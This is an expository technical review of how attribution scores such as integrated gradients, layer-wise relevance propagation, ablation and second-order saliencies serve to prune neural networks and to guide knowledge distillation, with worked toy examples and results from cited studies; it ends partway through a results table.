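# Using explanations to prune neural networks and to train student models

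## Scoring, pruning and distillation: the basic concepts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training runs the function on examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. The network is usually arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, sums the products and passes new numbers, called activations, to the next layer. Anyone with a copy of the network can inspect every weight, but a modern network has millions or billions of them, and nobody can tell from reading them why the network labeled a particular photograph "corgi".

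Attribution methods are one answer to this problem. They assign an attribution score to each input feature (such as a pixel or word) or each internal part of the network, estimating how much it contributed to the output. Researchers devised most of these methods to explain predictions to people, but engineers also use the scores in pruning and knowledge distillation. In pruning, they remove parts of a network to make it smaller and reduce the computation it needs, and the scores help them choose which parts to remove. In knowledge distillation, they train a small "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the scores give the student information beyond those outputs.

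Pruning and distillation both produce measurable results, such as the accuracy of the pruned network. That makes them attractive as tests of the explanations, which are otherwise hard to check because nobody has a list of the parts that matter.

### Networks as collections of components

For pruning, *Pruning By Explaining Revisited* (Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) treats a network as a set of linked components. A component can be a whole layer, a group of neurons, a convolutional filter (a small pattern detector that slides across an image), an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text or image) or a single weight. The number of components depends on which kind the researcher chooses. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) uses 22,720 components in the image classifier ResNet-50, where each is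 a filter, and 82,944 in a vision transformer, where each is one row of a weight matrix.

A component's score depends on the input. A filter that responds to fur may matter a good deal for a corgi and hardly at all for a fire engine. To get one number per component, Hatefi and colleagues average its scores over a set of inputs called reference samples. Researchers working on language models usually call these calibration data. The resulting ranking applies to inputs like these, and a component at the bottom may be indispensable for other inputs.

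### Ablation, gradients and integrated gradients

The most direct way to score a component is ablation, which means setting its output or weights to zero, or replacing its output with another constant, then running the network again and recording the change. Ablation needs a separate run for each component. Shah and colleagues point out that it also differs from true removal, because the rest of the network receives values unlike those it normally receives, which may cause part of the measured change.

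A faster method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an activation changes by a tiny amount. Gradient times activation is a straight-line estimate of what would happen if the activation went to zero, and a single backward pass through the network computes this estimate for every component. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived a similar pruning score as a first-order approximation to ablation. Their score estimates the change in the network's error, whereas attribution methods usually estimate the change in its output. To test it, they ablated each of the 4,224 filters in VGG-16, an image classifier they had adapted to 200 species of birds, and compared the resulting ranking with the score's ranking. Within layers, the rank correlation was 0.73 (1 would mean identical order), against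 0.27 for a ranking by the size of the weights. The quality of the approximation depends on the network and the task. In AlexNet, an older classifier, on the general photo collection ImageNet, the correlation was 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 for weight size.

The straight line fails wherever the function bends. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times activation gives x no credit, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 without it. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as a black image or a list of zeros. It moves from there to the actual input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

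score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ on the line from x′ to x

Here F is the network, x the input and x′ the baseline. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

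Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a path, integrated gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, notes that each known uniqueness result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller value. The Shapley method, a reasonable alternative that averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective.

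Integrated gradients originally scored inputs. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) extended the method to hidden units with conductance, the share of the input scores that flows through a given unit. For pruning, *SInGE* (Yvinec, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) shrinks a neuron's weights towards zero step by step and adds up the size of the weights times the size of the gradient at each step. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works without integrating along a path. It passes the output score backwards and divides it at each layer in proportion to contributions.

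### Pruning

Pruning is a search for a set of components that the network can do without. An exact search is infeasible because, as Molchanov and colleagues observe, the 4,224 filters of VGG-16 allow 2 to the power of 4,224 subsets. In practice, engineers work greedily. They rank the components by a score, called the pruning criterion, and remove the lowest-ranked until they reach the desired sparsity, the share of components or weights removed. *Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) describes this procedure as a loop of scoring, removing and, if desired, further training. It calls attribution scores "a natural candidate" for the criterion because they already measure each unit's contribution to the output.

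Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, wherever they are in the network. It can remove a large share of the weights, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from zeros scattered through a matrix. Structured pruning removes whole filters, neurons or attention heads. It usually removes fewer parameters for the same accuracy, but the smaller network runs faster on ordinary hardware.

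After pruning, engineers often train the network further. This fine-tuning can restore lost accuracy by letting the remaining components take over the functions of those removed. Molchanov and colleagues cut the computation of VGG-16 on ImageNet from 31 to 8 billion operations per image and measured how often the correct label was among the network's five best guesses. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.8% after pruning, then rose to 84.5% after five further rounds of training. This recovery is useful to engineers, but it makes the scores harder to judge, because the final accuracy reflects the network's capacity to recover as well as the quality of the ranking.

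Results without fine-tuning are easier to interpret. Yvinec and colleagues pruned ResNet-56, a classifier with 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. After they removed 75% of the parameters without retraining, accuracy was 42% when they ranked by weight size, 78% by gradient size, 92.4% by the product of the two, and 93.2% by their integrated version. At 90% removal, all three simpler criteria fell to 10%, the level of guessing, while the integrated version kept 85.4%. Integrating along the path therefore adds little to the product at 75% removal but a great deal at 90%, where many neurons have to be reduced all the way to zero and a gradient measured at the starting point is a poor guide. Their method differs from integrated gradients in the strict sense because it sums sizes, discarding the signs, and its scores do not add up to the output.

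### Teacher and student

In knowledge distillation, the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities, which carries more information than the correct label alone. For example, a teacher that assigns 80% to "corgi" and 15% to "fox" also conveys that the two look alike. The usual measure of success is accuracy, but a student can match the teacher's accuracy and still compute a different function, because the two models may make errors on different inputs. Two models that are each right on 70% of inputs could give the same answer on as few as 40%.

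Researchers therefore also measure agreement, the share of inputs on which student and teacher give the same answer, right or wrong. In *Good Teachers Explain*, Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024) used ordinary distillation to train a smaller student from a teacher with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. The student reached 71.8% accuracy but agreed with the teacher on only 81.2% of the images.

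A student can agree with its teacher on every ordinary test image and still rely on different features. Both may label a photograph "waterbird", one because of the bird and the other because of the lake behind it, and they will then disagree when the bird is in a forest. An accurate attribution map shows which region of the image the teacher's answer depends on, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's maps as well as its probabilities.

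### From usefulness to importance

A good explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on. According to Hatefi and colleagues, the more faithful the scores are, the less damage removing the lowest-scored components should do. This reasoning implies that removing low-scored components should do little damage and removing high-scored ones should do a lot, with random removal falling in between. For distillation, a student that receives the teacher's explanations should learn the teacher's function better than an otherwise identical student without them.

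Pruning criteria need to be compared with random removal, because many networks have redundant parts. Hatefi and colleagues measured how much of a network they could remove while keeping 95% of its accuracy on a simplified task with three classes. Using integrated gradients as the criterion, they could remove 15% of the filters of ResNet-50, compared with 5% at random. In a vision transformer, the same criterion did worse than random choice, with 39% of the attention heads removed compared with 47% at random.

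Dhamdhere and colleagues showed that conductance can locate filters on which a network's answers depend. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they ablated the filters with the highest conductance in an image classifier with 5,484 filters. On average, ablating 3.7 filters was enough to change the classifier's answer, and only three photographs needed more than ten. When they instead ablated the top ten filters ranked by another score, internal influence, the answer changed for only five of the 100 photographs.

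Inferring from such results whether an explanation is faithful can go wrong in either direction. In distillation, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues expect matching explanations to help if the explanations reflect how the teacher works. But an improvement in the student doesn't show that they do, because a map that merely marks where the object is would also help, even if the teacher never used that region. Pruning has a more basic problem, the meaning of "important", which can be shown with a network small enough to work out by hand.

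### An example with three units

Suppose the output of a network is

f = min(1, h₁ + h₂) + 0.3·h₃

and that all three units have the value 1, so that f = 1.3. The units h₁ and h₂ do the same job, and either of them is enough to bring the first term to its ceiling of 1. The unit h₃ does a smaller job alone. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used the same kind of ceiling to show how both ablation and gradients can miss a contribution.

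Ablating h₁ or h₂ alone changes nothing, because the other unit keeps the first term at 1. Ablating h₃ lowers the output by 0.3, so the ablation scores are 0, 0 and 0.3. Gradient times activation gives the same scores, since the first term is flat at this point. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero raises all three units together from 0 to 1. The first term grows at a rate of 1 with respect to both h₁ and h₂ for the first half of the path, then stays at its ceiling, where the rate is 0. The resulting scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.3.

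Now prune, always taking the lowest score first and breaking ties in favour of deleting h₁:

| Criterion | Scores of h₁, h₂, h₃ | Output after one removal | Output after two removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, scored once | 0, 0, 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Ablation, rescored after the first removal | 0, 0, 0.3, then –, 1.0, 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Integrated gradients, scored once | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
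| Random choice (average) | none | 1.2 | 0.77 |

Ablation picks the best single unit to remove, h₁, which leaves the output at 1.3. Integrated gradients picks h₃, which lowers the output by 0.3, a worse result than random choice would give on average. When two units are removed, the fixed ablation ranking deletes h₁ and h₂ and leaves 0.3, the worst possible result, while integrated gradients achieves the best. Rescoring the units after the first removal fixes ablation's mistake, because once h₁ is gone, removing h₂ would lower the output by 1.0. Yvinec and colleagues recompute their scores after every removal for this reason, and Molchanov and colleagues re-evaluate theirs between removals to allow for dependence between components.

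Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure different things. The ablation score of h₁ measures what the network loses if h₁ alone is removed. The integrated gradients score divides the credit for the output among the units that produced it. Neither score measures what the network would lose if h₁ were removed *after* h₂. These three quantities are the same when every component does a separate job, but they differ when components can replace each other. "Important" then has several meanings, and which one a pruning result favours depends on how many components are removed and in what order.

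Large networks contain the same arrangement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Earlier research had traced this ability to a circuit, a small part of the network that can do the task on its own. Three attention heads in the circuit help to write "Mary", and eight others can act as backups. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one, and ablating all three main heads lowers this margin by only 0.28. Ablating the main heads and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

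Gong and colleagues then tested how well different scores pick out the eight backups among the 141 heads left after excluding the three main ones. They measured the chance that a score ranks a backup above an ordinary head, where guessing gives 0.5. Single ablation reached 0.603. Their own score, which measures how much a head's ablation effect grows once the main heads are removed, reached 0.941. It applies the rescoring from the three-unit example to a real network. A variant of integrated gradients did no better than single ablation, reaching 0.581. Integrated gradients gave h₂ appropriate credit in the toy network because the path passes through states in which h₁ is weak, but a path between two inputs of a real network need not pass through any state in which the main heads have stopped working.

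The gap between single and joint removals also appears without a known circuit. Shah and colleagues removed random sets of 5% of the filters in ResNet-50 and predicted each set's effect by adding up its members' scores. With single-ablation scores, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.34. When they fitted the scores to 100,000 such joint removals for each image, the correlation on new sets rose to 0.65. Conductance predicted the joint effects poorly, although it had succeeded in finding decisive filters. Almost any score does well on some test. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that gradient times activation correlated with single ablation at 0.92 and conductance at 0.79, and explained that removing filters one at a time is nearly the same as taking a gradient.

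Researchers still disagree about why ablation underestimates some components. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that no component switches on. Instead, certain components oppose the main signal all the time, and deleting the signal removes this opposition, which looks like a repair. They tested this in four language models that judged statements true or false, by weakening the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. A component that switches on should stay flat at first and then rise. Of 81 downstream components, 68 changed linearly with the strength of the signal, 52 of them against it and 16 with it. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention changed linearly, and all seven opposed the signal. The linear relationship holds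 only within the range of activations that occur naturally, so the result does not rule out components switching on under more severe damage.

Their experiment matters in practice for every score based on ablation, because setting a component to zero removes a different amount of its signal than setting it to its average, and these amounts vary from one input to the next. Two researchers who ablate the same neuron in the same model can therefore get different scores for it just because they replaced it with different constants.

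## Estimating the damage of a removal: skeletonization and Optimal Brain Damage

*Skeletonization* (Mozer and Smolensky, 1988), one of the earliest pruning methods, was also a method of explanation. It removed the least relevant units from small trained networks, partly so that a person could describe what remained as a rule. Mozer and Smolensky thought that, for this purpose, a simple network that is right in 95% of cases may be preferable to a complex one that is always right.

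They first explain why large outgoing weights do not make a unit relevant. The effects of several large weights can cancel, or they can feed units that are already close to their maximum. A unit whose activation hardly varies is also dispensable, because a constant could replace it. Mozer and Smolensky therefore define the relevance of unit i by what happens when it is gone:

ρᵢ = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i)

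This is an ablation score that uses the network's error instead of its output. Because ablating every unit in turn is slow, they looked for an approximation. They imagine a gate αᵢ that multiplies the unit's activation oᵢ before it reaches the next layer. At αᵢ = 1 the unit works normally, and at αᵢ = 0 it has no influence. Relevance is the difference in error between these two settings, and the slope at the normal setting gives an estimate of it:

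ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, measured at αᵢ = 1

The estimate can be computed without changing the gates. The next layer receives the product αᵢoᵢ, so by the chain rule the estimate equals −oᵢ × ∂E/∂oᵢ, which is, up to sign, the unit's activation times the gradient of the error. Gradient times activation was therefore a pruning criterion in 1988, before it became a standard explanation method.

In their first toy problem, a network has four inputs whose correlations with the correct answer are 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The first input is enough to solve the task, but the trained network's weights (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01) follow the correlations. The estimated relevance is 0.46 for the first input and within 0.03 of zero for the others. Removing the first input raises the error by 5.36, so the slope-based estimate is too low by more than a factor of ten, but it correctly identifies the most important input.

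A second problem forced Mozer and Smolensky to change the error function they used to compute relevance. The network has to switch on when inputs A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). One hidden unit learns the rule and another learns the exception. By their count, the rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, yet with the usual squared error it scored 0.029 and the exception unit scored 0.033. The slope of the squared error is proportional to the remaining error, so examples the network already gets nearly right contribute almost nothing to the score. The network learns the exception last, so that single case dominates the scores. Mozer and Smolensky kept the squared error for training but computed relevance from the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the answer improves. The scores became 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for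 the exception unit.

They also trained a network to tell two groups of toy trains apart by seven features, although either of two pairs of features is enough. They removed one input at a time, retrained after each removal, and ended with a sufficient pair in all 100 runs. Random removal would succeed in 9.5% of runs, since there are 21 possible pairs. One sufficient pair is a long car and a triangular load, and the other is an open car and white wheels, so even this small task has no single set of features that matter.

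### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, scored single weights instead of units and took the vanishing slope as their starting point. If a change δwᵢ is made to each weight, a Taylor expansion gives the resulting change in the error:

δE = Σ gᵢδwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδwᵢδwⱼ (over pairs i ≠ j) + higher terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, or how quickly that slope changes as the weight changes. The mixed terms hᵢⱼ describe how the effect of changing one weight depends on another. The h values form a matrix called the Hessian, which has 6.5 million entries for the paper's network of about 2,600 parameters.

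Three assumptions make the formula usable. Training has reached a minimum of the error, so every gᵢ is zero and the first sum vanishes. The damage from deleting several weights is the sum of the separate damages, which removes the mixed terms. And the error is close to quadratic, which removes the higher terms. Deleting a weight means changing it by −wᵢ, and what remains is its saliency:

sᵢ = hᵢᵢwᵢ²/2

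A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, while a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 has a saliency of 0.1. Ranking by size would delete the first weight, doing five times as much damage as deleting the second. Computing the curvatures takes about as much work as computing an ordinary gradient, because both use a similar backward pass.

Le Cun and his co-authors tested Optimal Brain Damage on a network that read handwritten digits from postal codes, with 2,578 free parameters and about 9,300 training examples. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest ones, and random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or some 60%, with almost no change in error on the training or test data.

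Le Cun and colleagues also compared the sum of the saliencies with the error that the deletions actually caused. The two agreed up to about 800 deleted parameters, or 30%. Beyond that, the deletions did more damage than predicted, which they attribute to the neglected interactions between parameters and to higher-order terms, since later deletions involve larger weights. Retraining also helped them remove a further 30%.

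Like Mozer and Smolensky, they used their scores to examine a network. A chart of the saliencies in an earlier digit reader with 10,000 parameters showed, to their surprise, that whole groups of parameters were expendable. They removed the second-to-last layer, which halved the number of parameters. The squared error rose tenfold on the training data and by 50% on the test data, yet the network misclassified slightly fewer test digits than before. The saliencies estimate how much a removal raises the squared error, and a layer can reduce that error without helping the network choose the right digit.

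### Optimal Brain Surgeon and its descendants

Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the mixed terms. They also let the surviving weights change at the moment of deletion. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, asks which weight can go at the lowest cost if all the others adjust in the best possible way. With H as the full Hessian, the answer is

saliency of weight q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

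and the adjustment of all weights is −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) times column q of H⁻¹. If H has no mixed terms, the saliency reduces to that of Optimal Brain Damage. If all curvatures are equal as well, it reduces to ranking by size.

An example with three weights shows the difference between Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon. The first two weights equal 1 and the third equals 0.8, and each has a curvature of 1. The only interaction is a mixed second derivative of 0.9 between the first two, as happens when they receive nearly the same input. Optimal Brain Damage calculates saliencies of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.32, so it deletes the third weight. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes one of the first two and raises the other from 1 to 1.9, which increases the error by only 0.095. Deleting both of the first two without any adjustment would increase the error by 1.9, almost twice the 1.0 predicted by adding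 their saliencies.

In every problem that Hassibi and Stork examined, the mixed terms were large. They trained a network with nine weights to compute exclusive-or, a function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Ranking by size and Optimal Brain Damage each removed a different weight, and in both cases the network could no longer learn the function, even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon removed a third weight and restored perfect performance just by adjusting the remaining ones. In other training runs, the two older methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. On the three MONK's problems, a set of logical classification tasks, it reduced networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without retraining or losing accuracy. Hassibi and Stork note that such networks are simple enough for other methods to recover the logical rules behind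 the data. In later experiments, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues (1993) found that Optimal Brain Surgeon could lower the test error of a network whose training had stopped at the best moment, but Optimal Brain Damage could not.

When the score allows the other weights to adjust after a removal, a weight can score low because it is replaceable. The twin weights above contribute equally to the computation, and more than the third weight does, yet they score lowest because each can compensate for the loss of the other. This score is the right quantity to minimize when shrinking a network, but it is misleading as an explanation because it doesn't distinguish a heavily used but replaceable weight from an idle one.

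The method is still used to prune large language models. A Hessian for billions of weights is too large to compute, so Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, treat each layer separately and try to preserve its outputs on 128 passages of web text. Because these outputs are weighted sums of the layer's inputs, the squared error is exactly quadratic in the weights. The formulas of Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore hold exactly for each deletion, and the Hessian depends only on the layer's inputs. To save time, they work through each matrix from left to right and adjust only the weights they have not yet reached. They pruned OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, in about four hours on one graphics processor. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.35 before pruning and 8.21 after they removed half the weights. Removing the half with the smallest magnitudes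 instead raised it to about 43,000.

These scores contain no information about the model's final answer, since no gradient passes from the output back to the layer. SparseGPT is a very effective pruning method, but it doesn't explain why the model produced one word rather than another. *ROSE* (2026) changes the order in which SparseGPT removes weights, and *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) applies the same formulas to the singular values of weight matrices, which measure the strengths of the independent patterns that make up a matrix.

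### The first-order criterion

Molchanov and colleagues went back to the first term of the expansion, the one that Le Cun and his co-authors had set to zero. With h as a filter's activation and C as the network's error, their estimate of the damage is

|C(h = 0) − C(h)| ≈ |∂C/∂h × h|

At the end of training, the gradient is zero only on average over the examples. Suppose a filter has an activation of 1 on two images, and the gradient is +2 on one and −2 on the other. The signed scores cancel, while the absolute scores average 2. Molchanov and colleagues take the absolute value for each example before averaging, so their score measures how strongly the filter affects the error in either direction. They had evidence that this is the better quantity from an experiment in which they measured the effect of removing each filter, ranked the filters by it, and pruned without retraining. Removing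 the filters with the smallest absolute effect preserved more accuracy than removing those whose removal raised the error least or even lowered it.

The first-order score also took less time to compute. In their implementation Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long, although they say a better one might need only 50% more time. The first-order score matched the ablation ranking better on the networks adapted to birds and flowers, but Optimal Brain Damage matched it better on ImageNet. Across all layers of AlexNet, the rank correlation with ablation was 0.72 for Optimal Brain Damage, 0.67 for plain weight size and 0.55 for the first-order score. Without rescaling within each layer, the first-order score's correlation was only 0.11.

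Apart from the absolute value, this criterion is Mozer and Smolensky's gate derivative. It is also nearly an explanation. A classifier's training error is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so for a single image ∂C/∂h × h is the gradient-times-activation attribution for log p with the sign reversed. The saliency in Optimal Brain Damage is also close to an explanation. Hassibi and Stork approximate the Hessian near a minimum by averaging products of the output's gradients. For a network with one output F, this makes the saliency hw²/2, where h is now the weight's diagonal entry in the Hessian, equal to half the average of (w × ∂F/∂w)², the squared attribution score of the weight.

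"Explanation-based" and ordinary pruning therefore overlap, and researchers in each area use ideas from the other. *Shapley Value as Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning* (2020) lists the first-order score as one of four "attribution metrics", alongside the size of the weights, which doesn't depend on the input. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses the first-order score to extract circuits from image networks. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) cites Molchanov and colleagues as one source of attribution patching, a method for finding the parts of a language model behind a particular behavior. Attribution patching estimates the effect of replacing a component's value with its value on a different input, by multiplying the difference between the two values by the gradient. If the replacement value is zero, the result is the pruning score.

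The approximation has the same weaknesses when researchers use it to look for mechanisms. Kramár and colleagues found that it misses important components when an attention head is already close to its maximum, where the gradient is almost zero, and when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term, as Le Cun and his co-authors did for weights. They measured the error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, on the name-completion task of the previous section, the error fell from 18.1% to 12.0% with the correction, and to 3.0% when they divided the change into five steps and corrected each. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

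Zhang and Wang correct each component separately and leave out the interactions between components. Including them would require a number of computations that grows with the square of the number of components. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which selects weights for pruning by weight times gradient, states the same limitation: to first order, the predicted damage from removing several weights together is the sum of their individual scores.

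### Integrating the gradient on the way to zero

The five-step correction works because it measures the gradient again along the way. Yvinec and colleagues had applied the same idea to pruning with SInGE in 2022. With F as the network's output, the sum that they compute while shrinking a neuron's weights W is

score = Σₛ (size of μˢW) × (size of the gradient of F at μˢW)

The factor μ is slightly below 1. At 0.95, for example, about half of each weight remains after 14 steps. In ResNet-56, some individual neurons had small gradients at first that rose steeply as the weights approached zero.

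The gain in accuracy is probably smaller than their most striking figure suggests. They report 85.4% accuracy at 90% removal without fine-tuning, but they give the same figure, 85.38%, for a network pruned to that level with 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, so one of the two entries may be a mistake. At 85% removal, where the results do not have this problem, accuracy without fine-tuning was 19.1% for weight size, 28.3% for the gradient, 90.3% for their product and 92.8% for the integrated score. Most of the improvement comes from multiplying size by gradient, and integration adds 2.5 percentage points.

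SInGE also differs from integrated gradients in that it shrinks one neuron while the others keep their full weights, instead of changing everything together. In the three-unit network of the previous section, shrinking h₁ alone never changes the output, so its integrated score would be zero, the same as its ablation score. Integration accounts for changes in the gradient as the neuron shrinks, but it does not detect when another neuron can replace it.

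## Pruning image classifiers by relevance propagation

The scores in the previous section estimate the damage that a removal does, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides credit for the output. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to show which pixels led an image classifier to its answer. The method works backward from the output to the pixels and scores every neuron it passes. In 2019, Yeom and colleagues used these intermediate scores to choose which filters to remove.

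### How LRP divides the output

LRP calls its attribution scores relevance. It starts at the output neuron of the class to be explained, whose relevance is usually its own value. Every neuron then hands its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and a weight wᵢⱼ connects it to neuron j, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ, and it receives

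Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from each. Every neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it receives, so the total is the same in every layer and equals the output. This is called conservation.

Suppose a neuron has relevance 2 and receives contributions of 3 and −1. The contributions sum to 2, so the basic rule gives the first input 3/2 × 2 = 3 and the second −1/2 × 2 = −1. The negative score means that the second input is evidence against the class.

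Conservation alone does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that divides relevance by the absolute size of the contributions. In the case above, it would assign 1.5 and 0.5, which also sum to 2, but the input that worked against the class would appear to support it. They therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy, and researchers have since proposed several:

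| Rule | Score of the contribution 3 | Score of the contribution −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3 | −1 |
| Gamma (γ = 0.25) | 2.73 | −0.73 |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 4 | −2 |
| Positive-only | 2 | 0 |

The gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. The alpha-beta rule divides α times the relevance among the positive contributions and −β times the relevance among the negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, it becomes the positive-only rule, which ignores negative contributions.

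The basic rule is unstable when contributions nearly cancel. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron with a relevance of 2, the rule assigns them relevances of 60 and −58. The epsilon rule adds a small constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Hatefi and colleagues set this constant to one millionth, so their epsilon rule is practically the basic rule.

In many image classifiers, the basic rule equals gradient times input. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie* that this holds if the network consists only of linear layers, max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values) and ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero). If the relevance of an active neuron j is its activation zⱼ times the gradient gⱼ of the output, then neuron i receives (aᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ) × zⱼgⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼgⱼ from it. Summed over all j, this is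 aᵢ times the gradient with respect to aᵢ. The same holds for hidden neurons, so in such a network the basic rule ranks components by gradient times activation. Mozer and Smolensky ranked them in much the same way in 1988, but used the gradient of the error.

Yeom and colleagues score a filter by adding up its relevance over all positions in the image and then combining the results across the reference samples. They start each backward pass with a relevance of 1 for the correct class, whatever the network's actual output, so that images the network is unsure about count as much as the others.

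They see conservation as a practical advantage. Gradient-based scores can have very different scales in different layers, and without rescaling, a global ranking sometimes removed filters that connected the input to the output. LRP scores needed no rescaling. But conservation also affects which layers lose filters. If the scores in each layer sum to 1, the 64 filters in the first layer of VGG-16 average 1/64 each, while the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer average only 1/512. Hatefi and colleagues explain the high scores in the first layers of ResNet-50 this way. A filter can therefore rank low partly because its layer has many filters.

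### Pruning with the positive-only rule

Yeom and colleagues chose the positive-only rule for all layers, partly because its scores change smoothly from one reference sample to the next. They first tried it on toy networks that sorted points in a plane into two or four classes. The networks had three layers of 1,000 neurons each. They scored the neurons on between 1 and 200 reference points per class, removed the 1,000 lowest-scored of the 3,000 neurons in one step, and repeated the experiment 50 times for each setting.

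Before pruning, the network for the four-class task classified 95.0% of the training points correctly. With five reference points per class, accuracy was 91.9% after pruning by LRP, compared with 77.3% for the first-order score of Molchanov and colleagues and 68.0% for the gradient alone. Removing the neurons with the smallest weights gave 91.0%, almost the same as LRP. With one reference point per class, accuracy with LRP fell to 63.0%, far below that of pruning by weight size, which needs no reference points.

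LRP and weight size preserved the networks about equally well but ranked the neurons very differently. The first 250 neurons on the two lists overlapped by 0.2%, 3.3% and 9.8% in the three tasks, while two random selections of that size from 3,000 neurons would overlap by 8.3% on average. Yeom and colleagues conclude that the criteria find valid but completely different solutions. This is slightly too strong, because the networks they compared had 1,000 neurons removed, and the first 1,000 neurons on the two lists overlapped by 42% in one task, compared with 33% expected by chance.

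The first-order score shows the reverse pattern. In the two-class tasks, it shared 64% and 67% of its first 1,000 neurons with LRP, yet the networks pruned by it were much less accurate. Two criteria can remove mostly the same neurons and still give different results if they differ on a few that the network needs. The first-order score was also unstable at that end of the ranking. When Yeom and colleagues drew new reference points, it kept only 46% to 51% of the same neurons among its first 250, while LRP kept 93% to 94%.

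These networks have far more neurons than their tasks require, and many different subsets of them can perform the tasks. Good accuracy after pruning by LRP shows that the remaining neurons were sufficient, but not that the removed neurons were unimportant in the intact network, since pruning by weight size kept many of the neurons LRP removed and gave about the same accuracy. The experiment's four criteria did not include random removal, so it is unclear how hard it was to find a sufficient subset.

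### Larger classifiers, with and without retraining

Yeom and colleagues then pruned classifiers they had adapted from ImageNet to smaller photo collections, such as Scene 15 (15 kinds of scene) and Event 8 (eight kinds of sports event). They removed 5% of the filters at a time and retrained after each step. The table gives test accuracy in percent and, for two of the criteria, how many billion operations the pruned network needs per image.

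| Network, task and share of filters removed | Intact | Weight size | First-order | LRP | Operations, first-order | Operations, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Scene 15, 55% | 88.3 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 85.4 | 2.45 | 3.01 |
| ResNet-50, Event 8, 55% | 96.2 | 88.3 | 87.6 | 94.2 | 2.48 | 3.10 |
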